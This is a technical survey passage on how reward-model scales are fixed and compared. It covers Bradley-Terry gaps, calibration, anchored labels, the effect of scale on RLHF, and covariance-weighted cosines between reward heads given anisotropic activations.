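Sun and colleagues work out one case in which annotator skill can't be separated from the spread in response quality. They assume that an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the utility gap and β is the annotator's ability. If utilities follow a normal distribution, the share of correct labels depends only on β times the standard deviation of the utilities. The share is 67.5% when this product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. That increase could come from better annotators or from responses that vary more in utility.

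Noise that is the same everywhere changes only the length of w, but uneven noise also changes its direction. Suppose people value accuracy and warmth equally, so the utility weights are (1, 1). Some pairs differ only in accuracy, and annotators judge these carefully (b = 0.5). Others differ only in warmth, and annotators judge these erratically (b = 2). The best-fitting head is then (2, 0.5), and its raw cosine with (1, 1) is 0.86. Two groups with identical values could therefore produce heads that point in different directions just because one group found some judgements harder.

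### Uses that need only the ranking

Some uses of a reward model ignore the sizes of the gaps. If a developer samples ten responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, any reward function with the same ranking gives the same result. Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency. A learned reward r̂ is order-consistent with the true reward r if

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

for any two responses, which means that r̂ = f(r) for some strictly increasing function f. They argue that this is all a reward model needs for optimising responses, and that predicting the correct preference shares is a harder problem than developers have to solve.

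Order consistency fixes only the ranking of rewards, so it leaves much more than the scale free. For example, cubing rewards of 0, 1 and 3 gives 0, 1 and 27. The ranking stays the same, but the upper gap grows from twice the lower gap to 26 times.

Sun and colleagues use this freedom to propose a simpler training method. An ordinary classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. These rewards are on a different scale from Bradley-Terry rewards. Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and annotators compare each with the other two equally often. The top response wins 88% of its comparisons with the middle one and 98% of those with the bottom one, for an average of 93%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.6. The classifier's rewards would be 2.6, 0 and −2.6, which are in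 the right order but 30% too far apart for the Bradley-Terry formula.

For linear heads on one backbone, a complete ranking of every conceivable pair fixes the direction of the weight vector w and leaves only its length free. If two weight vectors point in different directions, some difference vector gets a positive gap from one and a negative gap from the other. Two heads that agree on every conceivable pair must therefore be positive multiples of each other. Real response pairs cover a limited set of difference vectors, so two heads can agree on all of them and still point in different directions. For example, the heads (1, 1) and (3, 1) have a raw cosine of 0.89, yet they agree on every pair in which one response is higher on both coordinates.

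### Labels that the model can fit perfectly

Large reward gaps are hard to measure. Sun and colleagues' analysis shows that a small error in a predicted probability p changes the gap by about that error divided by p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, an error of half a percentage point changes the gap by 0.02. At p = 0.99, the same error can change a gap of 4.6 to 4.2 or 5.3.

When a pair has only one label, or all its annotators agree, the observed share is 100%. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the loss −ln σ(g) keeps falling as the reward gap g grows. The same happens across the whole dataset if it is linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector gives the chosen response the higher reward in every training pair. Doubling that weight vector always lowers the loss, so no finite length minimizes it.

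The simplest example has a single pair with difference vector (0, 1) and unanimous labels. Gradient descent increases the second weight at a rate of 1 − σ(g), where g is the reward gap, which here equals that weight. Once g is large, the rate is roughly e^(−g), so the weight grows like the logarithm of the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate). It reaches 6.9 after 1,000 units of time and 13.8 after a million.

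Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, without regularisation, gradient descent on separable data turns w towards the max-margin solution. This is the direction that makes the smallest gap in the training data as large as possible for a given length of w. Convergence is very slow, and the loss can be tiny while w is still some way from that direction, so two runs that stop at different times can differ in the direction of w as well as its length.

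This growth also reduces the random start's effect on the raw cosine. In the earlier example, where 73% of labellers preferred the first response, two random starts led to heads with a raw cosine of 0.35. With unanimous labels and 1,000 units of training time, the same starts lead to (0.6, 6.9) and (−0.8, 6.9), and the raw cosine is 0.98. The first weights are as random as before, but the second weights, which are fitted to the labels, are now much larger. A higher cosine between two training runs may therefore reflect longer training or more lopsided labels, and is not evidence that the runs agree more in the unseen direction.

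Developers have several ways to stop the growth, and each leads to a different scale. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% with something slightly lower. Weight decay stops the growth where its pull equals the gradient. For the single pair above, the second weight ends at these values:

| What stops the growth | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Training ends after 1,000 units of time | 6.9 |
| Training ends after 1,000,000 units of time | 13.8 |
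| Label smoothing to a 95% target | 2.9 |
| Label smoothing to a 90% target | 2.2 |
| Weight decay with coefficient 0.01 | 3.4 |
| Weight decay with coefficient 0.1 | 1.6 |

How often reward models reach this regime depends on which parts of the model the developers train. A head with 4,096 weights can fit any labels on 4,096 pairs if the pairs' difference vectors are linearly independent. With a frozen backbone and 80,000 pairs, mistaken and contradictory labels will usually prevent a perfect fit. A trainable backbone with billions of parameters could memorise every label, but a single pass through the data normally ends well before that happens.

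The treatment of labels changes the scale of the reward even when the model is far from fitting the data perfectly. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. One version used the actual share of votes, and another used only the majority verdict, so that three votes out of four counted as unanimous. The majority version produced larger reward gaps. For models of three billion parameters trained on the MultiPref dataset, it was more accurate on the RewardBench benchmark, at 75.9% against 71.7%. But on PPE-P, a set of human preferences, its Brier score was worse, at 0.295 against 0.236. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.25. The majority version was right about 57% of these pairs but still scored worse than 0.25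 because its probabilities were too confident.

### A factor that moves between the head and the backbone

The reward is the product w·h, so multiplying h by 10 and dividing w by 10 changes no reward. When developers train both w and the network that produces h, this rescaling can happen in many ways. For example, the normalisation step before the head usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and multiplying all these numbers by 10 makes h ten times longer. The loss depends only on the product, so it is the same for both versions.

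The length of w alone therefore doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. In Hong and colleagues' experiments that length barely changed, so any growth in the reward gaps must have come almost entirely from the backbone. If weight decay applies to the head but not to the normalisation step, it shortens w, and the backbone can compensate by lengthening h. A head that is twice as long as another therefore doesn't necessarily give rewards that are twice as large, or stronger preferences. The standard deviation of the reward gaps on a common set of pairs is a better measure, because it doesn't depend on how the network divides the scale factor between w and h.

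### How far published scores differ

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* shows that published reward models have little in common in this respect. The study had ten models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-token answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, then calculated the mean, variance and skewness of the scores over the tokens that the models share. Skewness is positive when a distribution has a long tail on the high side.

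| Reward model | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 11.99 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −18.7 | 5.72 | 1.12 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 9.56 | 1.13 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.1 | 0.03 | 1.76 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | −14.2 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | −6.8 | 2.60 | 1.67 |
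| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 1.06 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | −5.3 | 1.96 | 1.46 |

The means can't be used to infer preferences, because all the answers belong to one prompt and the prompt offset is arbitrary. The variances measure gaps between scores, since the variance of a set of scores is half the average squared gap between two scores drawn at random. The typical gap is about 4.9 for the first Skywork Gemma model and 1.4 for its second version, though both have the same developer, base model and size. For ArmoRM it is below 0.05. If ArmoRM's scores were log-odds, people would be almost indifferent between "love" and a fragment of computer code.

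Most of these tokens make no sense as answers and are unlike anything in the training data, so the variances are only a rough guide to the scale on ordinary responses. The score distributions of the two Skywork Gemma models also differ in shape, with skewness values of 0.07 and 0.88. Standardising the scores would not remove this difference, because neither a shift nor a positive scale factor changes skewness.

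### Why regression gives a head other units

Some developers train a head on ratings instead of comparisons. Annotators give each response a number, say from 0 to 4, and training minimises the squared difference between w·h + b and that number. ArmoRM's 19 scores come from this kind of training. The ratings fix the overall level of the reward, so the bias b now receives a gradient. They also fix its unit, which is one rating point. If the developer multiplies all the ratings by 25 to get a 0 to 100 scale, every weight becomes 25 times as large.

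A Bradley-Terry gap of 1 always means that the higher-scoring response is predicted to win 73% of comparisons. A gap of one rating point could correspond to a 60% win rate in one dataset and 95% in another, depending on how consistently people judge.

The two methods also respond differently to noise. If annotators' ratings become more erratic without a bias in either direction, the average rating for each kind of response stays the same, so regression finds the same weights, only less precisely. In a Bradley-Terry model, doubling the noise halves every reward gap. For people who value accuracy and warmth equally but judge warmth erratically, regression on ratings would give weights of (1, 1), while comparisons gave (2, 0.5) in the example above. The cosine between these two vectors is 0.86, so a regression head and a Bradley-Terry head could differ by this much because of the training methods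 alone, even with the same backbone and annotators.

### Putting rewards on a common scale

One remedy is to calibrate each model on preferences that it hasn't seen. Temperature scaling changes the predicted share to σ(gap / T), where T is the positive number that gives the lowest loss on held-out pairs. A temperature fitted to the training pairs would preserve the model's overconfidence about labels it has memorised. If a model assigns a gap of 4 to held-out pairs on which 73% of people agree, T is 4. For a linear head, this is the same as dividing w by T, which changes neither rankings nor cosines but lets a gap be read as a log-odds again. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits one temperature for each scorer on 11,026 pairs and then tests the probabilities on 11,535 pairs with different prompts.

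The same process can be applied to a model trained by regression. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained by ordinal regression, which predicts a place on an ordered scale. The paper treats the gap as a sign of confidence and converts it with σ(a × gap + b), a method called Platt scaling. After a and b were fitted on half of one part of RM-Bench, the average difference between confidence and accuracy on the other half was below 3%. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any step function that never decreases. It suits a model that gets the order right but whose gaps follow no simple formula.

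Calibration is specific to the annotators and pairs used. Two models calibrated on the same set have reward gaps in the same unit, the log-odds of those annotators' preferences, but this unit still depends on how noisy the annotators are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* adds that the right conversion to log-odds can differ between domains, such as coding questions and creative writing, and that it goes out of date during reinforcement learning as the language model's responses change.

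The word "calibration" also has other meanings in this literature. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model calibrated if a response's score matches its rank among responses that the original language model writes to the same prompt. For ten prompts with 100 responses each, the scores mostly did not match the ranks, and the size of the mismatch varied by prompt. Even a model with perfectly correct log-odds would usually be uncalibrated in this sense, because ranks are evenly spaced and log-odds need not be. *CHARM* (2025) compares the win rates implied by a reward model with those implied by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on language models' answers. Elo ratings use the same formula as Bradley-Terry rewards but a different unit, with 174 Elo points equal to a reward gap of 1. *CHARM* corrects a tendency to favour particular language models' responses, which no single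 scale factor could remove.

Standardising needs no labels. One chooses a set of reference pairs, computes both models' reward gaps on them, and divides each model's gaps by their standard deviation. If one model's gaps are 2, 4, 4 and 6 and another's are twice as large, the results are identical. This removes any difference in scale, including one caused by moving a factor between w and h. It also removes real differences in confidence, such as that between a model trained on careful annotators' labels and one trained on erratic annotators' labels. The result depends on the choice of reference pairs, since a model may have large gaps on pairs about mathematics and small ones on pairs about style.

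To get past the limits of comparisons, one needs judgements of single responses. Fang and colleagues study a model in which people's valuations of a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, both of which the network predicts. The probability that the first of two responses wins is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Because the noise can now vary, the scale is no longer fixed. Multiplying every r and every s by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every r.

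Their solution is to set two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, and to record for each response whether its value exceeds each of them. This sorts responses into bad, normal and good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, let the thresholds be −1 and 1. If a response exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. If a second response exceeds them 98% and 50% of the time, z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. People value the two responses equally on average but disagree more about the first. A single threshold would determine only the ratio (r − τ₁) / s.

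The two thresholds thus identify the mean and spread for every response, and they also remove the prompt offsets if they have the same meaning for every prompt. The unit is still arbitrary, because thresholds of −10 and 10 would multiply every mean and spread by ten. In the experiments, another reward model or a language model judge supplied the threshold labels, with quantiles of its scores as the cut-offs. The thresholds are therefore only as absolute as those scores, and a prompt offset in the scores can carry over into the labels.

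After training on MultiPref, the three-billion-parameter anchored models scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, compared with 73% for the same model without anchors. Removing the ambiguity may explain part of this gain, but the labels also brought in information from stronger models, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses good, normal and bad labels to push a model's predicted ratings into the matching part of a fixed scale. Across four model sizes, this changed the average benchmark score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. The small effect is unsurprising because the benchmarks mostly test whether the better response ranks higher. An absolute scale helps with decisions such as rejecting every response below a cut-off, which prompt offsets would otherwise make unreliable.

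### Scale in reinforcement learning

The penalty that keeps the language model close to the reference model during RLHF is β times the KL divergence, the average of ln(π / π_ref) over the model's own responses. Under the best model for this objective, the odds between two responses to a prompt are

π(A) / π(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp(gap / β).

Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. If reward gaps are true log-odds and β is 1, the formula multiplies the reference odds by the odds that people prefer A to B. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 1.6, and a gap of 5 multiplies them by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Reusing a value of β from another project therefore makes sense only if the reward models have the same scale.

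Order consistency is therefore too weak a requirement here. A change in β can undo a scale factor but not a general increasing function. For example, cubing rewards of 0, 1 and 3 gives 0, 1 and 27. This changes the ratio between the gaps, so no choice of β gives the same best model for both sets of rewards. Some training algorithms, such as GRPO, standardise rewards. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This cancels the scale separately for each prompt, but also enlarges gaps that were small because the responses were about equally good.

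Scale affects the speed of training too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is how much rewards vary over the responses that a language model writes to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Halving all rewards divides the variance by four, which raises this lower bound by about 60%. A developer could offset a change of scale alone with a larger learning rate and a matching β, so the researchers put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. The remaining variance depends on whether a reward model gives clearly different rewards to the responses that the language model tends to write.

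The main experiment used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and compared six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of data. The sixth was a compressed version of the true reward that kept every ranking but separated the responses less, so it had 100% accuracy and a reward variance of only 0.11. The five trained models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, and they correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of responses from the language model being trained. That language model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, improved much more slowly on the true reward when trained with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the other five. Across the six reward models, the correlation between reward variance and the improvement in true reward after one pass through the prompts was 0.83. Because there were only six, and one was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, this figure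 doesn't show how strong the relationship is among ordinary reward models.

High variance doesn't make up for low accuracy. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but those gains didn't carry over to the true reward. By contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for choosing the best of several samples, whatever its variance. The order-consistency argument holds there because the choice depends only on the ranking.

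## How uneven activations distort the angle between two reward heads

The raw cosine between two reward heads can have the wrong sign even when they share a frozen backbone. The cosine weights all coordinates equally, but responses may differ ten times as much along one coordinate as along another. Most of the reward gap then comes from the coordinates where responses differ a lot.

### How uneven activations are

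Activations are isotropic if they vary equally in every direction. Researchers often measure departures from isotropy by averaging the raw cosine between the hidden vectors of randomly chosen words. The average is near 0 for evenly spread vectors and near 1 for vectors packed into a narrow cone. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports an average of 0.46 for wav2vec2, a speech model, and finds that a few coordinates with very large values dominate the cosines.

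Ethayarajh found this unevenness in 2019 in the early language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, as *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of it to a few "rogue" coordinates, often one to three per model. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described "massive activations", which according to *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) can be 100,000 times larger than the other values.

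Recent measurements differ so much between models that no general correction factor could work for all of them. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activation was around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7B OLMo model. In the models with very large values, one or two directions held 50% to 90% of the variance in some middle layers, while the other models needed hundreds of directions at every depth. Among the token embeddings of six recent language models, *Kronecker Embeddings* finds about 60 times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next-highest model.

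*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports the lengths of hidden vectors in a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, measured at the token whose activation the head multiplies. The test set had 799 pairs written by Claude, each with a harmful and a sound response. The vectors for the harmful responses had an average length of 146.4, and their mean had a length of 144.4. The ratio of 0.986 shows that these vectors are nearly parallel, because vectors in unrelated directions would largely cancel and leave a short mean. If they all have about the same length, the average raw cosine between two of them is 0.986², or 0.97.

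By the Pythagorean theorem, each hidden vector then has a shared part of length 144 and an individual part of length about 24. The shared part adds the same constant to every reward, so it doesn't affect the gaps between rewards. Massive activations may be harmless for a similar reason. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that once a massive activation appears in Qwen3-4B, that token's hidden vector keeps nearly the same direction whatever the input. Such tokens also mostly come at the start of a text, while a reward head uses the text's last token.

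Whether the angle between two heads is misleading depends on how unevenly the difference vectors vary. One has to measure that unevenness separately, so high average cosines alone don't show that the angle is misleading.

### The correlation of reward gaps

Suppose we want to know whether two heads, w₁ and w₂, value the same things in responses. We choose a set of reference pairs and compute both heads' reward gaps on each pair. For a pair with difference vector d, the gaps are w₁·d and w₂·d. Their product is w₁ᵀ(ddᵀ)w₂, where ddᵀ is a table with d_i d_j in row i and column j. (The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.) Let S be the average of these tables over all reference pairs, called the second-moment matrix. The average product of the gaps is then w₁ᵀSw₂, and the average squared gap of the first head is w₁ᵀSw₁. Dividing as in a correlation gives the covariance-weighted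 cosine:

w₁ᵀSw₂ / √(w₁ᵀSw₁ · w₂ᵀSw₂)

A correlation also subtracts the means, which are zero here if each pair counts in both orders, because swapping the responses turns d into −d. Datasets usually list the chosen response first, so a standard correlation routine would subtract the average gap, which is the part on which both heads agree with the annotators. For gaps of 2, 4, 4, 6 from one head and 1, 2, 4, 5 from the other, the correlation is 0.89 with this subtraction and 0.97 if every pair counts in both orders.

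Suppose S is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so responses typically differ by 10 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second. For the heads (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1), the average product of the reward gaps is 100×0.3×0.3 − 1×1 = 8. Each head's average squared gap is 100×0.09 + 1 = 10, so the correlation is 0.80. The raw cosine is (0.09 − 1) / 1.09 = −0.83.

| Heads | Raw cosine | Gap correlation | Pairs ranked the same way |
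|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1) | −0.83 | +0.80 | 80% |
| (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1) | +0.92 | −0.60 | 30% |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | +0.98 | 94% |

The last column assumes that the difference vectors are normally distributed, so two heads with gap correlation ρ agree on a fraction 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of the pairs. The heads in the top row rank four in five pairs the same way, but would look nearly opposite if their raw cosine were read as a measure of agreement.

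We can picture this calculation by multiplying each weight by the typical difference on its coordinate. The heads (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which point in similar directions and have an ordinary cosine of 0.80. When S is not diagonal, we multiply both heads by the matrix square root of S instead.

The covariance-weighted cosine doesn't depend on what preference data leave free. The bias and any prompt offsets cancel in d. Multiplying a head by a positive number changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. If v is an unseen direction on the reference pairs, then Sv = 0, so adding v to a head doesn't change the cosine. For example, the heads (0, 1) and (7, 1), which had a raw cosine of 0.14, have a gap correlation of exactly 1 on a pair with difference vector (0, 1). Weakly determined directions still affect the cosine, but only as much as they contribute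 to the gaps.

### Why S must come from differences within prompts

A large pool of hidden vectors is easy to collect and needs no pairing, but its covariance matrix includes variation between prompts as well as variation between responses to the same prompt. Let B be the covariance matrix of the prompts' average hidden vectors, and W the average covariance matrix of the responses to a single prompt. The pooled covariance matrix is B + W. For two responses drawn independently for the same prompt, S is 2W, because the prompt's average cancels in the difference. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the correlation, but B can change it greatly.

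Suppose the first coordinate records the subject of the conversation, so it varies greatly across prompts but hardly at all between responses to the same prompt. The pooled matrix might then be diag(100, 1) and W diag(0.01, 1). The cosine between the heads (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1) is +0.80 under the pooled matrix and −1.00 under W. Both heads give high rewards to the same subjects, but they disagree about almost every pair of responses. The pooled cosine measures agreement about prompt offsets, and preference data contain no direct evidence about those.

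Using the second-moment matrix of the pooled vectors without subtracting their mean is even worse. In the Llama-based reward model above, the mean would account for about 97% of the total (144.4² out of 146.4²). The result would depend heavily on whether both heads have a positive dot product with the mean, even though that dot product only shifts all of a head's rewards by a constant.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) shows that little of the variation across pooled responses concerns preference. In two-dimensional plots of activations from several model families, the clouds of chosen and rejected responses mostly overlapped, though their centres were clearly apart. Randomly reassigning the labels made the centres coincide, so the separation reflected the labels. The separation was smaller on HH-RLHF, whose annotations are noisier.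 The plots display the largest sources of variation, which are probably subject and style. Using a matrix that gives most weight to these sources would mean comparing heads mainly on things that don't distinguish a good response from a bad one.

### When the raw cosine is adequate

If S is a multiple of the identity matrix, the factor cancels and the two cosines are equal. How much they can differ depends on the eigenvalues of S, which are the average squared differences along its principal directions. If the largest eigenvalue is κ times the smallest, the gap correlation of two perpendicular heads is at most (κ − 1) / (κ + 1) in absolute value, by Wielandt's inequality.

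| Largest eigenvalue relative to smallest | Largest gap correlation at a raw cosine of 0 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

A raw cosine is therefore a fair approximation only if the typical differences along the principal directions are within about 10% of each other (κ = 1.2). Transformer activations are usually much less even than this.

The measures also both show no relationship when the raw cosine is zero and one of the heads lies exactly along a principal direction. Luo and colleagues' heads meet this condition because principal component analysis produces directions that are perpendicular and uncorrelated on the data. Yet heads 9 and 26, which tied at 79.8% on user-friendliness, would rank 0.798² + 0.202² = 68% of those pairs the same way even if their mistakes were independent. That agreement comes from the heads' average gaps, which principal component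 analysis subtracts, and it is measured on a narrower set of pairs than the one that produced the directions.

Gap correlations also have a different chance level from raw cosines. For two random heads, the typical size of a gap correlation is √(sum of squared eigenvalues) / (sum of eigenvalues), which equals 1/√k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions. If difference vectors had the effective rank of 34 that Hong and colleagues found for hidden vectors on RM-Bench, this size would be about 0.17. A gap correlation of 0.2 between two trained heads might therefore be no better than chance, even though a raw cosine of 0.2 would be far outside the range of chance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly reports a baseline from random matrices beside its data-weighted cosine for matrices when it compares attention heads, which are transformer components unrelated to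 reward heads.

### Other ways to weight the coordinates

For word vectors, Mu and Viswanath (2018) recommended subtracting the mean and deleting the few directions with the most variance, which they argued reflect word frequency more than meaning. For reward heads, subtracting the mean is harmless because it cancels in the differences, but deleting the dominant directions can be a serious mistake. In the example with S = diag(100, 1), deleting the first coordinate from (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1) leaves 1 and −1, whose reward gaps have a correlation of −1. The actual rewards include the first coordinate, and their gaps have a correlation of +0.80.

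Large activations also aren't necessarily noise. *Embracing Anisotropy* finds that a few coordinates with large values distinguish domains and matter greatly for performance. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that the concentration of variance may be a form of dimension reduction that helps models generalise. If a head uses such a coordinate, a comparison of heads should include it.

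Timkey and van Schijndel proposed a milder remedy for hidden vectors, per-coordinate standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. A head's weights must be multiplied by the same standard deviations to keep the reward unchanged. With standard deviations of 10 and 1, multiplying turns the heads (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of +0.80. Dividing the weights by mistake would give (0.03, 1) and (0.03, −1), with a cosine of −1.00. Even the correct version ignores relationships between coordinates. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a standardised cosine of 0 but a gap correlation of 0.9.

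Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus raised a more basic objection to raw cosines in 2024, questioning whether the cosine between embeddings really measures similarity. They studied recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Under one common training objective, multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by a positive number and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by that number leaves the predictions and the penalty unchanged, but changes the cosines between items. Some choices of scaling factors make every item similar only to itself.

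A reward model has the same freedom in the normalisation step before its head. Suppose one network has S = diag(100, 1) and the heads (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1). Another network could produce a first coordinate ten times smaller and have the heads (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both networks would give identical rewards, but the raw cosine between the heads would be −0.83 in the first and +0.80 in the second. Freezing the backbone gives both heads the same coordinates, but the choice of coordinates is still arbitrary.

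Park and colleagues addressed this arbitrariness for language models in 2024 with the causal inner product, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reviews. Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, its row of the unembedding matrix. A two-valued concept, such as male or female, corresponds to the direction between the vectors of matching tokens, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, as with gender and language. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues' specific version uses the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, weighting every token equally.

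A reward head replaces the unembedding matrix, so we can apply this formula to two heads. The result shows how they relate to concepts in the language model's vocabulary, but the calculation uses no response pairs. The formula also gives every nonzero vector a positive length, even along directions in which the reference pairs never differ. The heads (0, 1) and (7, 1) therefore have a cosine below 1 even when they assign identical gaps to every reference pair. The same is true for any other inner product of this kind, including the raw one.

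| Weighting | Matrix between the heads | Does rescaling a coordinate matter? | Do unseen directions matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Identity | Yes | Yes |
| Per-coordinate standardising | Diagonal of S | No | Usually |
| Covariance weighting | S | No | No |
| Causal inner product | Inverse covariance of unembedding vectors | No | Yes |

Covariance weighting is the right choice for testing whether two heads reward the same differences between responses. Its main limitation is that the result holds only for the reference pairs.

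### Estimating the correlation from a limited number of pairs

The gap correlation can be computed without estimating S. With 4,096 coordinates, S has more than eight million distinct entries, and a thousand reference pairs seem far too few to estimate them. Computing each head's gap on every pair and correlating the two lists of a thousand numbers gives exactly the same result as the matrix formula. If the gaps are roughly normal, the standard error is about (1 − ρ²) / √n for n independent pairs, whatever the number of coordinates. For a correlation of 0.80 and 1,000 pairs, it is about 0.01. Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent, so resampling whole prompts is a safer way to estimate the error.

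The reference pairs must be ones that neither head was trained on. If there are fewer pairs than weights, two heads trained on the same pairs can fit the labels perfectly. They would then agree on the order of every pair, even if they disagreed widely on new responses.

Estimating S becomes a problem when a method needs its inverse, for example to find the head that best fits a set of preferences. With 1,000 pairs and 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,096 eigenvalues of the estimated matrix are exactly zero, so the inverse doesn't exist. Adding pairs improves the estimate slowly. If all the true eigenvalues were 1, random-matrix theory implies that the estimated ones would fall between about 0.09 and 2.9 with 8,192 pairs, and between 0.60 and 1.50 with 80,000. Inverting the matrix turns an eigenvalue of 0.09 into about 11, so the directions whose variance the sample most underestimates get the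 most weight.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which Ledoit and Wolf worked out for covariance matrices in 2004. It replaces S with (1 − λ)S + λmI, where m is the average eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. This stabilizes the inverse by raising the smallest eigenvalues. Shrinkage isn't suitable for the gap correlation, because adding the identity pulls the result toward the raw cosine, which includes the unseen directions. For example, shrinking diag(100, 1) with λ = 0.1 gives about diag(95, 6). The correlation for (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1) then falls from 0.80 to 0.18, and the one for (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1) changes sign, from −0.60 to +0.22. Software that shrinks covariance matrices by default could therefore distort a comparison that needed no shrinkage.

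### How distances between responses shape the learned head

Uneven activations also affect which head training produces. Each pair's gradient is a multiple of its difference vector d, so pairs with longer difference vectors move the weights more. Suppose S is diag(100, 1) and the true weights are (0.01, 0.1), so that both coordinates contribute equally to the gaps. If training starts from zero, the average first step is proportional to S times the true weights, which points along (1, 0.1). The fully trained head points along (0.1, 1). Stopping very early and training to the end therefore produce heads with a raw cosine of 0.20 and a gap correlation of 0.71, even with the same data and starting point.

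Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, study this effect in reward models whose backbones and heads train together. The head's gradient has length (1 − σ(gap)) × ‖d‖, the prediction error times the length of the difference vector. They derive an upper bound for the backbone's gradient that is also proportional to ‖d‖, assuming that responses with similar hidden vectors are affected similarly by changes in the network's parameters. This assumption need not hold, but they checked its consequence by measuring the correlation between ‖d‖ and the gradient of the reward gap over the whole network. The correlation was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training.

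In RewardBench, a benchmark with four categories of response pairs, the reasoning pairs had the shortest difference vectors and received the smallest gradients. Two programs can be identical except for one wrong variable, so their hidden vectors are close even though only one program works. The hidden vectors of a refusal and a harmful answer are much further apart. Even among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those with longer difference vectors received larger gradients. Hong and colleagues found that the imbalance can widen during training, as difference vectors grow on average and a tail of very long ones develops.

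Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss of each pair by μ / ‖d‖, where μ is a running average of ‖d‖. Suppose two pairs have a gap of 0 and difference vectors of length 10 and 1. Ordinary training gives the head gradients of length 5 and 0.5, while NormBT with μ = 5.5 makes both 2.75. The gaps still change by unequal amounts, because a step along d changes the gap by the step's length times ‖d‖. With a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary training changes the two gaps by 0.5 and 0.005, and NormBT changes them by 0.275 and 0.0275.

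They trained reward models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets and measured accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent:

| Backbone and data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | All categories, standard loss | All categories, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
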